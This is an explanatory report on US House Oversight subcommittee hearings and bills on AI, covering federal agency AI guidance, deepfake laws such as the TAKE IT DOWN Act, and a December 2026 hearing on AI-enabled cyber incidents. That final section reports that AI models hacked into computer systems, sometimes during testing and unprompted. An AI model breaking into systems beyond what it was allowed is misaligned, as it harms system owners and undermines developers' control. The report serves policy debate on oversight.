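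In other programs an error does much more harm. Ho said that 44 percent of denials of SNAP benefits, which help poor households buy food, were inaccurate. An official can practically review one family's file, and the family has a lot to lose. But Ho cited this figure as an example of human error, so a right to a human decision would not guarantee a better one. A second check might help more, whether a person or a machine made the first decision.

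OMB could have avoided the postal problem by limiting the opt-out to rights-impacting AI, as long as agencies did not apply that label to mail sorting. Most officials probably wouldn't, but a cautious one might, because the mail carries ballots and benefit checks. Goodloe and Nodurft worried about this kind of uncertainty.

### OPM's missing count

On 17 January 2024, Mace returned to the subject of OPM. In the House Oversight Committee's *Toward an AI-Ready Workforce* (2024), she says that Congress had told OPM three years earlier to identify gaps in AI talent and create a job category for AI, and that OPM had done neither.

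OPM had already sent agencies a list of skills for AI jobs, the first of several steps the law required, according to Federal News Network's *OPM takes first step to identify what federal employees need to know*. MeriTalk reported that OPM planned to validate the list and then write guidance on classifying AI jobs. In February, OPM began a survey to check the skills but was still behind on other duties, according to Nextgov's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). The Government Accountability Office had criticized the delays in December. Mace's complaint was therefore fair, although the law also let OPM update an existing job category instead of creating a new one.

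Counting AI workers was harder than she suggested. She asked Timi Hadra, an IBM executive, whether IBM knew how many of its employees were qualified in AI, and Hadra did not have the number. Costis Toregas of George Washington University, the minority witness, said the field still lacked standard terms for AI skills. Cybersecurity had taken at least eight years to develop its own. OPM could hardly count AI workers before deciding who qualified as one, but that does not explain why the agency took so long to start.

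Hadra also said that requirements in federal contracts kept out people who had completed IBM's six-month apprenticeship. A contract might, for example, require a cybersecurity analyst to have a bachelor's degree or four years of experience. Some agencies had relaxed these requirements, but she thought too few had.

### The fight over the Defense Production Act

In December, Mace noted that the executive order mostly addressed risky uses of AI instead of regulating the technology itself, which she called "a critical distinction." By 21 March 2024 she was much more hostile to the order. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) records her calling the order's use of the Defense Production Act "quite frankly, illegal." Attorneys general from 20 states had made a similar argument to the Commerce Department the month before.

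Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, set out the legal case most fully. The act exists to make sure the country can produce what it needs for defense and disaster recovery. Chilson said the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no shortage to fix. He said the reporting rule would generate sensitive documents but would not increase production. He also argued that the president could not use the act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills.

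Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, two think tanks that favor free markets, agreed that the order went too far. Huddleston feared that developers would feel they needed permission to innovate. Mace was also concerned about security, because the order would have the Commerce Department collect the secrets of leading AI companies, and hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email account the year before.

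Turner Lee, the minority witness, called the order "preparation" rather than overreach. She pointed out that the Defense Production Act applied only to parts of it, while the rest covered areas such as the AI workforce, research and consumer protection. She also thought clear expectations would help companies innovate. She said the White House had turned to the act because Congress had not legislated, and that Congress could solve the problem by setting its own limits.

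Connolly made the same point more sharply, noting that none of the 28 bills had become law and arguing that the president had a duty to act on an urgent subject when Congress would not. Timmons agreed that Congress was too slow but said this did not give the president a right to legislate.

The defenders made a good case that the country needed an AI policy. They were less convincing on whether this law allowed the reporting rule, because inaction by Congress does not expand the powers granted by an old statute. Turner Lee did not cite any part of the act that authorized the rule. The critics' case was also incomplete. Thierer and Chilson said they knew of no earlier use of the act to extract information from companies, but a lack of precedent does not show that the act forbids it.

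Connolly also noted that witnesses chosen by the majority had praised the order in December. He read three quotations as if they came from three people, but two were from Ho.

### What became of the guidance

OMB completed its memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10, in 2024, more than two years after the legal deadline. It issued another on buying AI the same year. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and OMB replaced both memoranda that April. AI Law Wiki's *AI in Government Act of 2020* traces M-24-10 and its replacement, M-25-21, to the 2020 law.

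If OMB had met its September 2021 deadline, agencies would have had more than three years to work under the first memorandum before the presidency changed hands. Because OMB was late, the memorandum lasted about a year, and agencies and their suppliers then had to adjust to another set of rules.

Trump could revoke the order on his own, but only Congress can repeal the AI in Government Act of 2020. That law still requires OMB to update its guidance every two years, and under the version the House passed, each update gives agencies a new 180-day deadline for their plans. If M-25-21 counts as an update, those plans were due by October 2025. The Advancing American AI Act also requires the inventories for five years, a period that was due to run past the end of 2026. The AI in Government Act's section on the AI Center of Excellence was set to expire after five years, in December 2025.

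## Deepfake hearings, bills and later AI hearings, November 2023 to December 2026

The subcommittee held two hearings on deepfakes, on 8 November 2023 and 12 March 2024, between its hearings on agencies' own AI. Members raised election tricks, phone scams and wartime propaganda but spent most of their time on sexual images of women and girls.

### Sexual images

At the first hearing, Connolly cited a study that classified 96 percent of deepfake videos as nonconsensual pornography. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University and the minority witness, said women were the main subjects of 99 percent of deepfake pornography, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024). By March, Connolly was citing a newer study that put the share of pornography at 98 percent.

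These percentages show what people mostly used deepfake videos for, but not how many victims there were. They also leave out cloned voices, which scammers were already using on the phone. Citing Overton's written testimony, Miller (2023) reported in *Transcript* that the number of deepfake pornographic videos had risen 464 percent in a year.

Deepfake tools had become much easier to use, and by 2023 anyone could run them on an ordinary laptop. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had managed research at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which began a program in 2014 to detect altered images. He said few people there had imagined how quickly automated tools would improve. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organization WITNESS, said that one minute of audio was enough to fake a voice and that consumer apps could remove the clothes from a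 photo of a woman.

### Why detection and labels fall short

Eric Burlison asked whether software could recognize deepfakes. "Not reliably enough," Doermann said, and guessed that it was 85 percent accurate. Each time researchers released a detector, people making deepfakes could use AI to remove the traces it relied on. Overton added that early studies had found higher error rates for videos of people of color.

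Even a far better detector would raise many false alarms on a large platform. Doermann gave the example of one that is right 99.9 percent of the time. If people upload 100 million genuine images and videos in a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, the platform has 100,000 false alarms to deal with.

Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that sells tools for authenticating images, suggested instead attaching a record of origin to each image when it is made. Truepic's software records the time, date and place when someone takes a picture, and uses cryptography to bind them to the file. AI image generators can attach a similar record that labels their output as synthetic. Truepic belongs to a coalition that had developed an open standard for these records so that they could move between devices and platforms.

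Timmons asked whether the government could require such records and treat a video without one as malicious. Doermann replied that people making illegal images would ignore the rule and could forge the records. Most genuine videos in 2023 also had no such record, so a missing one would have proved very little.

Labels are more useful to people who want to be believed. Ibrahim, a former diplomat, had seen governments at the United Nations dismiss real images of violence as fake. Researchers call the advantage gained from such false denials the "liar's dividend," and it grows as the public gets used to deepfakes. Truepic had worked with Microsoft in Ukraine to help document destroyed buildings in a form that would be harder to dismiss. But Gregory warned that governments could misuse labels for surveillance. He wanted labels to show how an image was made but not who made it, because a political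 satirist might have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Gregory also pointed out that neither detection nor labels do much for the victims of sexual deepfakes. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude image of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake. Doermann suggested searching for the original pornographic film or the victim's face. This could help platforms find the images, but they would still need a reason to remove them. He said sites earned money from clicks and were hard to persuade to act if the material was legal.

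### The Westfield case and the gaps in the law

Dorota Mani testified in March 2024 about her daughter, one of several girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey whose classmates had made AI nude images of them the previous October. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024), she said the school had announced the girls' names over the intercom and suspended one boy for one day. Its code of conduct mentioned Walkmans and pagers but not AI. A school district in Beverly Hills had just expelled five students over a similar incident. Neither needed a new federal law to punish students, so part of Mani's complaint was about Westfield's decisions.

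John Shehan of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, said it had received 36 million reports in 2023. About 4,700 concerned AI-generated content. That was probably an undercount, because the center depends on companies to look for the material and report it. More than 70 percent of the 4,700 reports came from platforms other than the companies whose AI had produced the content. Shehan praised OpenAI for its reporting and said Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, had not registered to report.

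Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that existing law covered most misuse of AI and that police and prosecutors should enforce it. "Fraud is fraud," he said, whether the criminal uses a robot or a human impersonator. He cited the calls that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, and said investigators had found the culprit without any new law. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant behind the calls in June 2025, which weakened the example.

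Szabo did want new law on sexual deepfakes. He said that the law on child sexual abuse material required a real photograph, so offenders could escape it by altering an innocent one. This overstated the gap, because the federal definition already covered images altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct. It was less clear whether the definition covered fake images that showed only nudity, as in Westfield.

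The gap was wider for adults. A 2022 law lets people sue over the disclosure of their intimate images, but whether it covers digitally altered ones is "not settled," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Almost all states had laws against "revenge porn," but Overton said those did not clearly cover deepfakes either.

Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, and the minority witness, wanted criminal penalties as well as lawsuits, because suing is expensive and many of the people who make these images have no money to pay damages. He also said that removing the images afterwards rarely works, so the law has to deter people from making them. He gave the example of Taylor Swift, who could not get all the sexual deepfakes of her off the internet despite her wealth and lawyers. One set had more than 45 million views before the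 platform X took it down.

But deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Nick Langworthy, a New York Republican, told the hearing that over 99,000 internet addresses in the United States had distributed known child sexual abuse material in three months, and that investigators had looked into only 782 of them. On this point Szabo was right to demand more enforcement, since a new crime would add to the workload of investigators who were already following up less than 1 percent of these leads.

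Connolly worried about free speech and asked about a cartoonist who uses AI to draw a politician as the emperor with no clothes. American law gives critics of public officials wide protection, and he thought it would be difficult to write a ban that did not also cover satire. Waldman saw little difficulty. Courts had long allowed laws against fraud and defamation, and the supreme courts of Minnesota and Illinois had upheld state laws on nonconsensual pornography. Those laws dealt mainly with real images, though, so the rulings did not settle the question for fake ones.

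### Mace's bill and the law that passed

On 6 March 2024, between the two hearings, Mace introduced the Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act (H.R. 7567). The bill would have made producing or distributing a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent a federal crime. The first hearing had exposed the gap the bill addressed, and Mace promoted the bill at the second. Her three cosponsors were Republicans Anna Paulina Luna, Matt Gaetz and Bob Good, according to her office's *Mace Introduces Bill Aimed to Combat the Growing Threat of Deepfake Pornography* (2024).

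The bill concerned criminal law, so it went to the House Judiciary Committee, where Mace's subcommittee had no authority. ProPublica's *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2024* lists no action after the referral, and the bill expired with the 118th Congress. Mace reintroduced it on 1 April 2025 as H.R. 2564. It went to the same committee again, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2564 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows no progress since.

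Two other bills took different approaches. The Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which New York Democrat Joe Morelle first introduced in 2022, proposed both criminal penalties and a right to sue. Connolly and Langworthy were among its cosponsors. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, another New York Democrat, introduced a bill on victims' lawsuits on the same day that Mace introduced hers. LegiScan's *US HB7569* lists Mace as a sponsor of Ocasio-Cortez's bill and shows that it also went to the Judiciary Committee. Morelle suggested combining the overlapping bills.

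Congress instead passed a Senate bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It covers much, but not all, of the same harm as Mace's bill. The table compares the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) with the 2025 version of her bill, the *Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

| | Mace's bill | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
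|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake without publishing it | Crime, up to 5 years in prison | Not covered |
| Publishing one | Crime, up to 5 years | Crime, up to 2 years, or 3 if the victim is a minor |
| Threatening to publish one | Not covered | Crime, up to 18 months, or 30 if the victim is a minor |
| Publishing real intimate images | Not covered | Crime, with the same maximum as for deepfakes |
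| Platforms' duties | None to remove images on request | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |

Under the act, students who post a fake nude image of a classmate commit a federal crime if they mean to humiliate her. It does not criminalize making the image and keeping it on a phone, although Mace's bill would cover that. If the victim is an adult and the image caused harm, prosecutors don't have to prove that the publisher meant harm. This partly follows Overton's advice to avoid strict tests of intent.

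The act also handles Connolly's emperor example better than Mace's bill does, because it exempts images of adults that depict a matter of public concern and the bill does not. The act applies only if a reasonable person could not tell the deepfake from a real image, and the bill has a similar test. Both tests could cause a problem if someone publishes a realistic sexual image with a large "made by AI" label. The publisher might argue that nobody would take the image for real, even though, as Gregory had explained, the label would do little to reduce the harm to the victim.

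Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against those that don't comply. Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. A platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, but victims still have to send a request to each site that hosts their images.

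In July 2025 Mace introduced the RESPECT Act, which would raise the new law's maximum sentences. The maximum for publishing a deepfake would rise from two years to five if the victim is an adult and from three to ten if the victim is a minor (Office of Rep. Nancy Mace, *Rep. Nancy Mace Files Bill To Crack Down On Revenge Porn*, 2025). The bill would not make it a crime to produce deepfakes. If Langworthy's figures are a guide, adding investigators would probably deter more people than lengthening sentences.

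### Bills on the government's own AI

Mace was better placed to advance bills about federal agencies, because those go to the House Oversight Committee, her subcommittee's parent. In July 2023 the committee approved her AI Training Expansion Act (H.R. 4503), which would have extended the training under the AI Training Act of 2022 to supervisors, managers and people in data and technology jobs. The bill came after the March 2023 hearing, where witnesses had asked for more expertise in government, but before the hearings on agencies' use of AI. It did not become law, and Mace revived the idea in 2025 with the AI Training Extension Act.

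After those hearings, Comer introduced the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act (H.R. 7532) in March 2024 with sponsors from both parties, including Mace, Connolly and Khanna. It would have combined the scattered laws on government AI and confirmed OMB's role in setting policy. Agencies would have had to publish a governance charter for each high-risk system and notify people when AI had substantially influenced a decision about them. The committee approved the bill within days, but it also expired with the 118th Congress.

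In June 2025, the full committee held a hearing on the government's use of AI, and on 17 September Mace's subcommittee discussed the future of AI more generally. The subcommittee also held a roundtable with Anthropic, the security robot maker Knightscope, and Fiddler AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems.

### AI-enabled cyber incidents, December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the subcommittee met jointly with the House Oversight Committee's panel on economic growth, energy policy and regulatory affairs to discuss the response to AI-enabled cyber incidents (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). Over the previous six months, AI models from several leading companies had hacked into computer systems, in some cases while the companies were testing the models. Johnson reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) that in many cases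 nobody had asked the model to break in.

Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to put "mandatory guardrails" on the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The companies would have to test their strongest models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to regulators, and give independent evaluators enough access to check that the safeguards work.

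Required tests could reveal a dangerous model before its public release, but they might not prevent incidents like the one that led to the hearing, since a model can break out during testing. Chilson and the evaluation organization METR both attributed the hacks partly to companies that had deliberately lowered their safeguards for testing, according to Johnson. A law requiring more testing would also need to set security standards for the tests. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, made a related point, saying companies could not call their models too strong to control "if they leave gaps in their own systems."

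Chilson, who had argued against the Biden administration's reporting rule in March 2024, told members to "put our existing laws to work." He objected to describing the models as having gone rogue. He said people had designed the test environments, issued the passwords and set the goals, and he argued that the law could require those people to take reasonable care. He wanted the FTC to use its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices to investigate how AI developers protect their systems and data.

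He also conceded that if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm, there could be a "clearly defined duty" to reasonably reduce grave risks from the most advanced AI, according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. His position is fairly close to Plummer's on what companies owe the public. But a duty of care mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong and a regulator has found out, whereas Plummer wanted outsiders to check beforehand.

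Burlison asked where existing laws on fraud, theft and unauthorized access were inadequate "before we start writing new ones." One gap is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Johnson explained that a person is criminally liable under it only if they intended to get into a computer without authorization, which would be hard to prove if an AI model broke in on its own. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable for such hacks. Chilson's approach avoids the problem because regulators can penalize carelessness without proving intent.

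Burlison also doubted that Congress could keep up, because a regulation might take two or three years to develop and the technology would probably look entirely different by then. This is a good argument against detailed rules on how to build AI, but a weaker one against incident reporting, because regulators need to know who broke into what, and how, whichever model was involved.

Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also wanted more reporting. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water, to report cyberattacks, but the government had not yet put it into effect. Without it, he said, companies might report incidents "in some soda straw way" rather than to the government. The delay supports Burlison's point about slow regulation, but it also shows a risk of relying on existing laws, which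 may not have been implemented.

Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks wanted security teams to let AI detect and contain attacks by itself, because attacks produce too much data, too quickly, for people alone to find the important signals. His company sells such products, but the problem of speed is real. Schmidt had described a similar problem in war in 2023, although the stakes in cybersecurity are usually lower, since a defensive system that makes a mistake may just lock out a legitimate user.

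White reported that Mace suggested private organizations might need to lead the work on better safeguards. Democrats were less willing to leave it to them. In November, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy had already published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. It would require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose their use of AI to do AI research, and pay civil penalties for violations.

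### The change of control in January 2027

Democrats won control of the House in the November 2026 elections. The majority party chairs every committee and subcommittee, so Mace will lose the chair when the new Congress meets in January. Brown, the ranking member, is the obvious candidate to succeed her, but Democrats have not yet decided. They may also change the subcommittee's jurisdiction, as Republicans did in 2023 and 2025.

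At the December hearing, Democrats promised to investigate AI companies and write new rules for them. Investigating will be easier, because a Democratic chair of the full committee will hold the subpoena power that Comer has now and can use it without Republican votes. A new law would still need to pass the Senate and get either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Bills that have not passed by January, including Mace's deepfake bill and the RESPECT Act, will expire and have to be reintroduced.
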